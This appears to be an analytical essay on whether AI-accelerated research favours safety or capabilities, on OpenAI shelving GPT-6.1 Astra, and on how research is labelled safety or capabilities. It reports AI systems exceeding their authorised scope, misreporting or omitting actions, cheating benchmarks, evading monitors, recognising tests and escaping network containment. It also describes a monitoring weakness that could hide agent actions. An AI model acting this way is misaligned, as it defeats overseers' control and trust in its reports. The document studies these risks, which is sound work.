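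The index doesn't measure speed, because an agent can lead a task without making the whole field move faster. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. In November, the nonprofit METR published an estimate based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. It found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research. That would mean AI alone had made capabilities research at Anthropic roughly 1.8 times as fast.

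METR's figure is uncertain because its index relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR agreed with Anthropic in a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

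Staff can feel that their work has sped up much more than overall progress has. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. But research is also limited by computing power and the time experiments take to run. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that people would have to work about five times faster to double the pace of AI progress. Likewise, an agent that overtakes a human idea in six hours does not make alignment research as a whole several times faster.

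### When both kinds of research speed up

The race model can show what such a tool does to the order in which safety and dangerous capability arrive. Let W_S be the years of safety work still needed at today's pace, and W_C the years of capability work left before AI becomes dangerous. A tool multiplies the speed of safety work by a and the speed of capability work by b. Safety finishes first if

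W_S / a < W_C / b, or equivalently a/b > W_S / W_C.

Suppose, for illustration, that 8 years of safety work and 10 years of capability work remain. Without the tool, safety work finishes 2 years ahead. If the tool speeds up both fourfold (a = b = 4), safety work takes 2 years and capability work takes 2.5, so the lead shrinks to 6 months. If a were only 3 and b were still 4, safety work would take about 2 years and 8 months and finish about 2 months after capability work.

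In this example, safety work still finishes first as long as a/b is above 0.8, so a could be slightly smaller than b. But nobody knows how much work of either kind remains. Safety work finishes first if W_S is less than W_C without the tool, or less than (a/b) × W_C with it, so the tool improves safety's chances only if a is greater than b, and lowers them if a is smaller.

The shorter lead is not a problem if people have simply underestimated the amount of ordinary safety work. An extra year of it would take only 3 months with the tool. The danger comes from anything that takes the same calendar time as before, such as a new law, a long trial of a system in use, or the serial research that worried Soares. If one of the 8 years of safety work cannot be sped up, safety takes

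1 + 7/4 = 2.75 years,

and finishes 3 months after dangerous capability. Without the tool it would have finished 2 years before. The order changes once more than 8 months of the safety work resist acceleration.

Capability work can have a fixed part as well, such as the time needed to build data centres. If u years of safety work and v years of capability work cannot be sped up, safety finishes first when

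u + (W_S − u)/a < v + (W_C − v)/b.

If safety and capability each include one year of work that can't be sped up, safety takes 2.75 years and capability takes 3.25, so safety regains its 6-month lead. If only safety includes such a year and the capability speedup b is 4, the safety speedup a must exceed about 4.7 for safety to finish first. Once b reaches 10, capability takes only one year, and safety can't finish first however large a is.

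There is evidence of fixed or slower parts in ordinary AI development. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. In a forum post, Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if coding took half of working time and the other half is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double output. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. These limits also slow capabilities research, so they do not by themselves show that b will exceed a.

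Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing on the grounds that faster development leaves safety researchers less time with each generation of systems. The model also qualifies this argument, since the lost time matters less if safety research speeds up too. If tools double the pace of both, researchers can do the same amount of work with each generation, except for work that takes a fixed amount of time.

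### Who gets the AI labour

In 2022, OpenAI planned to train AI systems that were better than people at alignment research and use them to align stronger successors. An early critic objected that laboratories would by default use such assistants mainly to advance capabilities, because they already put more people and money into capabilities and competition would push them further in that direction. The critic added that laboratories could justify each capability gain as a way to build a better alignment assistant. By the critic's count, OpenAI had about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment, and an assistant that tripled everyone's productivity might preserve that imbalance.

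Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, had been more optimistic. He thought AI research assistants would help alignment more than capabilities, because alignment still needed basic ideas while machine learning progressed mainly through computing power. Once AI did much of the research, a laboratory could also easily move computing power from capabilities to alignment. He thought it was easier to ask for more resources than to ask colleagues to stop work they found exciting. The critic agreed that it was easier but thought those colleagues would have to stop anyway, because the main constraint would be the time left before someone built a dangerous system.

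The evidence since then favours the critic on both points. METR found that AI's contribution to research explained most of the acceleration at Anthropic and that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, so assistants do help capabilities a great deal. Moving computing power has also proved harder than Leike hoped. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superhuman AI. It disbanded the team the following year, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never kept the promise.

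In a rare published measurement of the split, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety. For research driven by AI, the figure was about 12%. Anthropic warns that computing power is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computation as training a frontier model, so the higher figure may not mean that automation favours safety. For a and b, the relevant comparison is between safety's share of the AI labour and its share of the research people were already doing.

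To see why, suppose a laboratory with the critic's headcounts gains AI labour equivalent to 390 researchers, and that progress is proportional to total labour. At its old pace, it would again need 8 more years of safety work and 10 of capability work.

| Share of AI labour given to safety | a | b | Safety takes | Capability takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2.6 | 4.4 | 3.1 years | 2.3 years | Safety second by about 10 months |
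| 20% | 3.6 | 4.1 | 2.2 years | 2.4 years | Safety first by about 2.5 months |
| 23% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 years | 2.5 years | Safety first by 6 months |
| 40% | 6.2 | 3.3 | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | Safety first by about 20 months |

The break-even share is about 18%. At 23%, safety gets the same share of the AI labour as it had of the human labour, so a and b are equal. A laboratory that starts with fewer safety researchers could make a and b equal with a smaller share, but it would probably also have more safety work left to do. Extra labour may also bring smaller returns in capabilities research because more people already work there, which would raise a relative to b at every share.

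Access matters as well as quantity. Laboratories have unreleased models stronger than the ones they sell, so their capabilities teams can use better assistants than safety researchers at universities and nonprofits can. Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, which helps outsiders catch up, but the same code could help a company automate capabilities research. Anthropic faced a similar choice over METR's report. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly by saying that the details could show other developers how to go faster.

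Giving safety researchers each new model first could tilt automation towards safety. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days could do this if safety teams may use the new model during the wait. Suppose a new model would raise both a and b from 4 to 6. Making capabilities researchers wait 90 days for it would delay dangerous capability by 30 days without delaying safety. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted would delay dangerous capability by less than 5 days.

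### Whether safety results are harder to check

AI agents progress fastest on tasks where a program can immediately check whether they have succeeded. Capabilities research has many such tasks. Chen and colleagues chose alignment failures that could also be checked this way, and they caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research. The agents in the earlier *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had a similar advantage. They outperformed people at a well-defined problem, training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

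Other alignment questions, such as whether a model would behave well once it could overpower its overseers, have no agreed way to score answers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that agents working on such questions could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, even if no agent tried to sabotage the research. They distinguish this from failing to find a solution, which people would at least know about.

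Undetected errors make the safety speedup, a, look larger than it is. Suppose a is 4 and the 8 years of safety work seem complete after 2 years, but a fifth of the results are wrong. Redoing them would take about 5 months, which fits within the 6-month lead in the example. But nobody would know to redo them, and developers might build the dangerous system believing they could control it. A mistaken capability result does less harm because the model fails to improve, and its developers or customers soon notice.

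Even with clear scores, a monitor caught deliberate cheating in 39 of the study's 1,601 methods. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a method the study reported, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Laboratories now use too many agents for people to check everything themselves. Anthropic runs about 30,000 at a time on its most-used internal platform, and according to Raj, its monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person.

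Slow tests could also keep *a* low. Chen and colleagues expect that some serious failures will appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that measuring them will take many long runs. If testing one method took two days, five agents could test only five methods in the 48 hours the study allowed, instead of about 150. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then keep improving, but more slowly than capabilities.

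The proposed remedies differ in how much they would also help capabilities. A system that predicts whether an experiment will work would save time on long safety tests, but capabilities researchers could use it to choose their own experiments, so it might raise b as much as a. A system trained to predict which alignment failures the next generation of models will have is more specific to safety. A tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a reliable test is also more specific to safety, because it would give automated alignment researchers a score to improve where they now have none.

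## GPT-6.1 Astra: safety fixes that allow a model to be released

A safety fix that adds no capability can still raise risk if it leads a company to release a model it was holding back. In September 2026, OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults in its behaviour.

### The cancelled launch

GPT-6.1 Astra was an update to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model at the time. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but said on September 28 that it had shelved the release. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes the model as better than its predecessors at writing and at completing long tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as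 Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

The model had two faults. It sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, and used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It also misreported which actions it had taken more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The first fault reversed earlier progress, since OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

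OpenAI withheld one version of the model but continued work on the underlying system. According to InfoCity, the company planned to investigate the causes of the faults and to use the model's base for more reinforcement learning and for new models in the GPT-6 series.

### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after it shelved 6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says OpenAI intended 6.2 for complex professional work, such as building financial models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that 6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

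These findings compare 6.2 with GPT-6 Astra rather than 6.1, so they don't show whether OpenAI fixed the faults. If the evaluations on which 6.2 and GPT-6 Astra had similar results included staying within scope, OpenAI had probably undone most of the damage there. But 6.2's reporting was still worse than GPT-6 Astra's in at least one way, although it may have been better than 6.1's. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment during internal training and testing. These measures can limit the harm from a fault without removing the fault.

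Models with similar alignment scores can carry different risks. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so the same rate of misbehaviour could do more damage. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

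### When a fix raises risk

Let p be the probability that a company releases a model, and r the probability that the model causes a catastrophe if it does. If a withheld model is harmless, the overall risk is p × r. A fix changes r from r₀ to r₁, but it may also change p from p₀ to p₁. It lowers risk only if

p₁ × r₁ < p₀ × r₀.

Suppose a fix cuts the chance of catastrophe after release from 10% to 4% and makes release 90% likely. These numbers are invented and not estimates for any OpenAI model.

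| | Release was unlikely | Release was likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of release without the fix | 20% | 70% |
| Chance of release with the fix | 90% | 90% |
| Overall risk without the fix | 2% | 7% |
| Overall risk with the fix | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The same fix raises risk by 1.6 percentage points in one case and lowers it by 3.4 in the other. The change has two parts:

p₁r₁ − p₀r₀ = p₀(r₁ − r₀) + (p₁ − p₀)r₁.

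The first part is the benefit in cases where the company would have released the model anyway. The second is the harm from releases that happen only because of the fix. When release was unlikely without the fix, the benefit is 1.2 points and the harm is 2.8. With these numbers, the fix lowers risk only if the chance of release without it was above 36%.

A benchmark would not reveal the problem, because the fix makes the model safer and no more capable, so the fix's ratio of safety to capability would pass any threshold. The harm comes from the company responding to the fix by releasing the model. On Carlsmith's scale, the fix extends the safety range, but the release also advances the frontier of what the company has deployed.

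Safety teams can still lower risk by finding and fixing faults, even if the fix alone raises it. Suppose that before its testers found the fault, the company was 90% likely to release the model and the risk was 9%. Finding the fault lowered the chance of release to 20% and the risk to 2%. Fixing it raised the risk to 3.6%, which is still 5.4 percentage points lower than before the testing. A company that would not have paid for testing without some prospect of a fix and a release should count the testing and the fix as one project.

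Whether a fix leads to release also depends on the company's standard for release. If the company refuses to release any model with more than a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, it will still hold back a model after a fix that lowers the chance only to 4%. The danger is greatest when a company holds back a model for one visible fault and releases it once that fault is gone, without asking how much risk remains. Jain named particular faults in the public explanation, but we can't tell from this whether OpenAI also applied a limit on total risk.

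### What the release model leaves out

Withheld models are not harmless. When OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, they were taking part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If h is the risk when the company withholds the model, the overall risk becomes

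p × r + (1 − p) × h.

If h is 3% and the fix does not change it, the risk in the case where release was unlikely is 4.4% without the fix and 3.9% with it. In this case, the fix lowers the risk whenever h is above about 2.3%, and it would lower the risk more if it also made the model safer inside the company.

The simple version also leaves out rivals' releases. Customers who cannot use one company's model may use another's, and by November the strongest models were close in capability. Mowshowitz notes that Epoch AI's capabilities index put GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 about level. Holding one model back prevents less harm if a rival's model would have exposed people to a similar danger. But a release can also push rivals to hurry their own, which would add to r.

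The release model also excludes benefits. A more capable AI can help people do their jobs and help defenders find security flaws before attackers do. Whether someone who values those benefits would accept the extra 1.6 points of risk depends on how bad the catastrophe would be.

Companies can also release only some of a model's capabilities. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. It gave its most advanced cybersecurity features only to a group of testers at first, and planned to extend access for defensive use later. Safety work was a condition of this partial release. If a fix makes ordinary use safe enough but doesn't make cyberattacks less dangerous, a limited release can provide much of the benefit with less of the harm.

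The weakest part of the calculation is r₁, because a company decides whether to release a model by looking at test results. If training only teaches a model to hide a fault from the tests, p rises to 90% while r stays at 10%, and the overall risk is 9%, which is higher than with no fix even if release was already 70% likely. In the 70% case, the fix lowers expected risk only if there is at least a 37% chance that it works as well as it appears to. The signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests make hidden faults a practical worry, although they don't show that its apparent improvement was false.

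### How long companies hold back

The chance of release without a fix depends on the time period. OpenAI was very unlikely to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after announcing that it would not. Over a year, it was much more likely to release some model built on the same base, since it had said it planned to make such models. Over that longer period, the fix mainly changes when people get the model and which faults it still has.

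If a company would otherwise have given in after six months and released the faulty model, a fix that lets it immediately release a safer one cuts the risk from 10% to 4%. Even if the earlier release brought dangerous AI forward by the full six months, that would add about half a percentage point to the risk, based on McAleese's guess about the value of alignment research, so the fix is clearly worthwhile.

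But if the company would have spent those six months finding a better fix that cut the risk to 2%, the quick fix doubles the risk. The effect of a quick fix therefore depends on what the company would have done without it. Christiano thought that companies without RLHF would have tried other quick fixes first, and companies under commercial pressure probably still would. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public.

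OpenAI's pause in training that autumn ended quickly once the company had made repairs. On September 20, a research model in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) used a flaw in OpenAI's network restrictions to reach a public chatbot, although it was supposed to be working offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other uses that gave them tools.

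During the 11-day pause in training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. Some of these let the agents move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI patched the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on October 1.

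These repairs made later training safer and allowed it to restart. They did more good if OpenAI would otherwise have resumed soon than if it would have waited for months. Outsiders can't tell which was more likely and have limited means of checking the repairs. The Straits Times adds that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

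A public commitment could make a hold last longer. Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause without a fix is therefore less likely when competitors are close, which is also when a company has the most to lose by pausing.

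Safety fixes look better when a company's commitment not to release an unfixed model is weaker, but only because the risk without the fix is higher. Suppose the chance of releasing an unfixed model is 20% under a firm pledge and 70% under a weak one, making the risk without the fix 2% and 7% respectively. With the fix, the risk is 3.6% under either pledge, so the fix raises risk under the firm pledge and lowers it under the weak one. A researcher at a company that has weakened its pledge therefore has more reason to work on fixes, although the company would have been safer with the firm pledge and no fix.

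### How much the commercial effect matters

In 2022, some safety researchers acknowledged that safety work could bring dangerous AI closer even if it adds no capability, because companies are more likely to deploy systems that seem safe. They thought this effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They also argued that this concern is too broad, because it would also count against any public discussion of AI risk, which might attract investment.

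Events in 2026 make the first step in that argument more plausible. OpenAI cancelled the launch of a flagship model because of how it behaved, and stopped training others because it could not contain them reliably. Fixing such problems can affect both which models people use and when training resumes.

The effect on timelines may still be small. Lifland estimated the effect of delaying one pretraining run by six weeks. If the effect of an 11-day pause were proportional, it would postpone dangerous capabilities by less than a day, though the pause might have mattered more because it stopped several kinds of work at once. Withholding a finished model probably delays research less than pausing training, because the company can keep building on the model. The 2022 argument therefore remains plausible about when dangerous AI will arrive, but it is weaker about the danger from releasing a model,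 which can be large even if the release doesn't speed up research.

Faults of this kind can also hold back capabilities more directly. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A developer that can't do both has to accept either an agent that gives up too easily or one that exceeds its authority. A method for doing both would let developers train more persistent agents, so it could raise capabilities even if no finished model were waiting for release.

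## Why many projects cannot be labelled safety or capabilities

A method that kept a persistent agent within its permitted scope would make the agent both safer and more useful, so a safety team and a capabilities team could each claim the project. Researchers have proposed several ways to classify such work, but these often put the same project in different categories.

### Five ways to draw the line

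Two teams with different aims can run the same experiment and release the same code, so labelling a project by its researchers' aims, though the simplest method, may describe the researchers more than the research. TW123, a forum user, suspected that many arguments about alignment and capabilities are really about whether someone is a good person for doing the work. A commenter on *The case for stopping AI safety research* gave aims more weight, expecting from the history of technology that research intended to solve real safety problems would do more good than harm.

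*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (Hendrycks and Woodside, 2022) asks whether progress on a safety problem would also improve general capabilities, regardless of the researchers' motives. These capabilities include prediction, classification, efficiency, reasoning, planning, following clear instructions and being informative, but not specialised uses such as climate modelling. On this approach, safety researchers should choose problems they can solve without improving any of these capabilities.

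In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo sorts research by its method and gives three reasons for not sorting it by its effects. Breakthroughs tend to be useful in ways nobody could predict, as when physicists studying how stars move found laws that govern objects on Earth. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Finally, most machine learning research improves performance on narrow tasks, so it advances neither alignment nor general capabilities.

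He looks for two traits instead. One is attention to the worst case, meaning rare misbehaviour that a model may show only when it expects to escape detection. The other is a "cognitivist" approach, which tries to understand what happens inside a model, whereas a behaviourist approach studies how training affects what the model does. Together they give a grid:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
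|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Ngo uses "capabilities research" for work near the top left of his table and "alignment research" for work near the bottom right. AI control, in the right-hand column, aims to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its developers. A commenter preferred to ask whether a method is "robust" or "fragile". A fragile method is good enough if people can repair the system after each failure, but a robust one is necessary if even one failure would be unacceptable.

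Another approach is to judge a result by who will use it. One AI researcher argued in 2024 that no technical advance is safe in itself, because an obedient AI can help its user build a dangerous one and a truthful AI can answer that user's questions. A reader objected that this describes successful alignment followed by a different failure. The reader argued that if the main danger is that people can't get AI to do what they intend, work on obedience probably lowers risk even though some users will abuse it.

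Some people deny that safety and capabilities research are distinct. A commenter on *The case for stopping AI safety research* wrote that "Alignment IS capabilities research", because companies want reliable control over the systems they sell. The forum discussion *Alignment and capabilities* began with a similar argument, that programmers intend a chess program to win, so a program that wins more often is both more capable and closer to what they intended.

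One person replied that if "capabilities" means anything that makes AI more useful to a company, then alignment is part of capabilities research, but only a very small part. They argued that faster chips and the transformer advanced capabilities and did nothing for alignment. The person who started the discussion disagreed, arguing that GPT-4 does what users intend better than GPT-3, mainly because of more computing power.

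They were using different definitions. The reply defined alignment by what an AI is trying to do, not by how well it succeeds. It described an AI that could plan, invent tools and do science but had no more compassion than a human sociopath. Such an AI would be profitable until it broke free, so developers could build it without ever learning how to make an AI kind. On this definition, some alignment problems are separate from capabilities because nobody has to solve them to make money.

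### The same three projects under each definition

Applied to three common kinds of project, the definitions give these labels:

| | Learning human preferences | Making models truthful | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher's aim | Depends on the team | Depends on the team | Depends on the team |
| A list of general capabilities | Capabilities for preferences about tasks, safety for lasting values | Capabilities for accuracy, safety for calibration and honesty | Safety for images, mixed for text |
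| Ngo's grid | Closer to capabilities | Depends on the method | Halfway between |
| Who uses the result | No fixed label | No fixed label | No fixed label |
| Alignment is capabilities research | Capabilities | Capabilities | Capabilities, if customers want it |

In preference learning, the label depends on whether a team models task preferences or lasting values such as wellbeing and impartiality. But even research on lasting values can raise capabilities. Under some ethical theories, whether an action is right depends on its consequences, so a team could apply those theories better by improving a model's ability to predict the world. Hendrycks and Woodside advise using the predictive ability the model already has instead.

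Ngo's grid doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of preference learning. RLHF is one step from scaling and three steps from agent foundations on the grid, counting moves along rows and columns. Ngo doesn't count steps himself, and he calls the exact placement of each field subjective.

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to resist inputs designed to cause mistakes. Hendrycks and Woodside found that almost no method for improving it in image models also raised ordinary accuracy. In text models, training on automatically generated attacks also did little for general capabilities, but training on adversarial examples written by people seemed to improve them. So whether robustness work counts as safety or capabilities research can depend on where the training examples come from.

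On Ngo's grid, adversarial robustness is two steps from each corner. It deals with the worst case, but he classes it as engineering because the best defences tend to be improvised fixes with little theory behind them. He says he wants to promote research that is worst-case, cognitivist or both, which would include adversarial robustness. Typical attacks used to make image models misclassify pictures, and now they also make chatbots ignore their developers' instructions. He expects the field to change further, with future attacks that may make models actively try to cause harm.

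### One training method, three kinds of truthfulness

Truthfulness seems easier to divide, because accuracy is a capability goal while calibration and honesty are safety goals. But a single training method can affect all three. Suppose a team asks a model 1,000 questions, rewards it for true statements and appropriate confidence, and then tests it again. These figures are invented:

| | Before | After |
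|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answer the model knows | 600 | 680 |
| Questions where it knows the answer but says something false | 100 | 40 |
| Questions it answers correctly | 500 | 640 |
| Average confidence it reports | 80% | 70% |
| Gap between confidence and share correct | 30 points | 6 points |

The share of correct answers rises by 14 percentage points. Of these, 8 come from greater accuracy, because the model has the right answer to 80 more questions, and 6 come from greater honesty, because it lies 60 fewer times. The gap between its confidence and its performance shrinks by 24 points. Lower reported confidence accounts for only 10 of those points, and more correct answers account for the other 14.

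The team could accurately describe this project as safety work that eliminated 60% of the model's lies and 80% of its overconfidence, or as capabilities work that taught the model 80 more answers.

A narrower method would be easier to label. If the team only lowered the model's reported confidence to 50%, that would close the gap without making any more of the model's answers correct. Hendrycks and Woodside note that many calibration methods adjust a finished model in this way. A method that removed every lie but taught the model nothing would raise the share of correct answers to 60%, so any higher score must include a gain in accuracy. But the team can only calculate the 60% limit if it can tell lies from mistakes, which may require looking inside the model.

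Honesty can also make a model more useful. In the example, users now receive 60 answers that the model previously withheld. Hendrycks and Woodside warn that lie detection could uncover hidden knowledge and so allow more advanced uses. They suggest that researchers might avoid this by studying how a model represents truth in general without extracting its knowledge. Ngo expects a similar side effect from research on eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to extract knowledge that models have but don't report. This research might, for example, help people use knowledge about protein folding hidden inside AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

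### Which danger, and in whose hands

People who agree about what a project does may still disagree about whether it lowers risk, because they fear different dangers. Suppose a new training method makes models follow their users' intentions more reliably. This reduces the risk of a catastrophic accident by 10% and the risk of losing control of AI by 5%. But the models also obey criminals more reliably, which increases the risk of catastrophic misuse by 10%. The table shows how two people with different estimates of the original risks would judge the method. The numbers are illustrative, and the risks are small enough to add together.

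| Danger | Effect of the method | If misuse is the main danger | If loss of control is the main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 10% lower | 1% risk falls by 0.1 points | 1% risk falls by 0.1 points |
| Misuse | 10% higher | 4% risk rises by 0.4 points | 1% risk rises by 0.1 points |
| Loss of control | 5% lower | 2% risk falls by 0.1 points | 10% risk falls by 0.5 points |
| Total | | Rises by 0.2 points | Falls by 0.5 points |

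Someone who worries most about accidents might even count ordinary capabilities research as safety work. A smarter AI is less likely to start a war by misunderstanding a military situation or to accidentally cause a nuclear meltdown. People who worry more about losing control of AI would probably reply that the same intelligence makes an AI harder to stop.

The dangers themselves are hard to separate. Ngo asked in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024) whether people should stop distinguishing between misuse, where humans use AI to do bad things, and misalignment, where AI decides to do them. In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* (2025), Stephen Casper similarly places harms caused by identifiable people or organisations on a spectrum from pure accident to clearly intentional act. A company that knowingly releases a poorly tested model is somewhere in the middle.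 A project that reduces accidents but increases misuse is therefore hard to assess in such a case, even with firm estimates for both.

The effect of a result also depends on who has it. Researchers have shown how easily people can remove the safeguards from Meta's open Llama models. One reader of the 2024 argument about users considered such demonstrations very positive because they improve safety culture. Another pointed out that this is true because the results are public. If only an unscrupulous company had the findings, it might use them to get around the safeguards.

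Timing also matters. In a 2023 talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger described a "ditch of danger" between systems too unreliable to use and systems people can trust. A partly aligned system is useful enough that companies have a huge incentive to deploy it, even though nobody fully understands how it works.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a badly aligned system has a 5% chance of wide deployment and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if widely deployed, for an overall risk of 1%. A first round of alignment research raises the chance of deployment to 80% and halves the chance of catastrophe if deployed to 10%, so the overall risk rises to 8%. A second round raises the chance of deployment to 95% and cuts the chance of catastrophe if deployed to 0.5%, so the overall risk falls to about 0.5%. Both rounds might use the same technique, and two reviewers who each saw a different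 round would disagree about whether that research raises or lowers risk.

### Not knowing the sign and having no single sign

People sometimes call a project's effect uncertain when the project would definitely raise or definitely lower risk, but nobody knows which. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of lowering risk by 0.3 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.2. On average it lowers risk by 0.1 points, so it is worth doing if nothing better is available. Better evidence could show whether it would raise or lower risk. Not knowing the threshold ratio, which nobody has measured, causes this kind of uncertainty.

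In other cases, we can't say whether a project lowers risk without specifying who will use its results. Suppose a method lowers risk by 0.3 points if only one careful laboratory uses it and raises risk by 0.2 points if every laboratory does. The method has no effect on risk until somebody uses it, so more experiments on it won't show whether it is good or bad in general. Once the team has chosen who will receive it, the question has an answer, though perhaps an uncertain one. Fields such as preference learning and interpretability contain thousands of such projects, so labels work worse for fields than for single decisions.

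People may also disagree about which catastrophes to count, and no measurement will settle that.

*Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* argues that much of the debate reduces a complicated situation to single quantities to maximise. It adds that saying alignment and capabilities work overlap, as people often do, hides most of the same complexity. One proposed remedy is to assess each research direction by its separate effects on many risks and benefits, and to call it safety research only if it is better for humanity than most alternatives. People could then apply the label only after this analysis, so it would be of little help to a student choosing a first project, who needs guidance before then.

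Case-by-case judgement also leaves much room for wishful thinking. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* observed that most of the ways a project could advance alignment haven't happened yet, so a clever person can argue for any conclusion. Researchers will prefer to conclude that their own work is good. A crude rule, such as avoiding anything that raises general capabilities, will reject some good projects, but researchers will find it harder to interpret in their own favour.

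### What measurement can settle

The hard cases don't make every case hard. Hendrycks and Woodside identify several areas where the direct effect on capabilities is easy to check or avoid:

- Much research on anomaly detection takes a finished model and tries to extract better warnings from it, which leaves the model's abilities unchanged.
- Research on trojans looks for hidden behaviour that a secret signal sets off. The attacks are too specialised to be useful elsewhere, and the defences are useful mainly for safety.
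- Training a model to avoid gaining unnecessary power restricts its options, so by default it makes the model less capable.

The last example has the opposite problem. Hendrycks and Woodside write that researchers will have to keep making such methods more robust to competition and pressure for productivity. They also list, without necessarily endorsing it, the objection that no military would want these methods without international coordination. As with adversarial training, the methods do little for safety if developers don't adopt them.

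*Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* draws a more favourable conclusion from the overlap between safety and capabilities. It lists ten recent techniques that people often describe as safety measures but that can also improve a model's performance, including several variations on RLHF. Companies adopt such techniques willingly. It also predicts that early investment will make expensive methods cheaper, as happened with solar power, whose price fell from $100 a watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. The analogy is imperfect because cheap solar panels replace coal, whereas an alignment technique that improves performance becomes part of the system it is supposed to make safe.

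Checks on a single model still miss what other people later build on the research, as they would have with induction heads.

### Why rough labels may be good enough

One critic of the 2024 argument about users compared it to announcing that ball bearings aren't perfect spheres, because every category is an approximation and should be judged by whether it is a good one.

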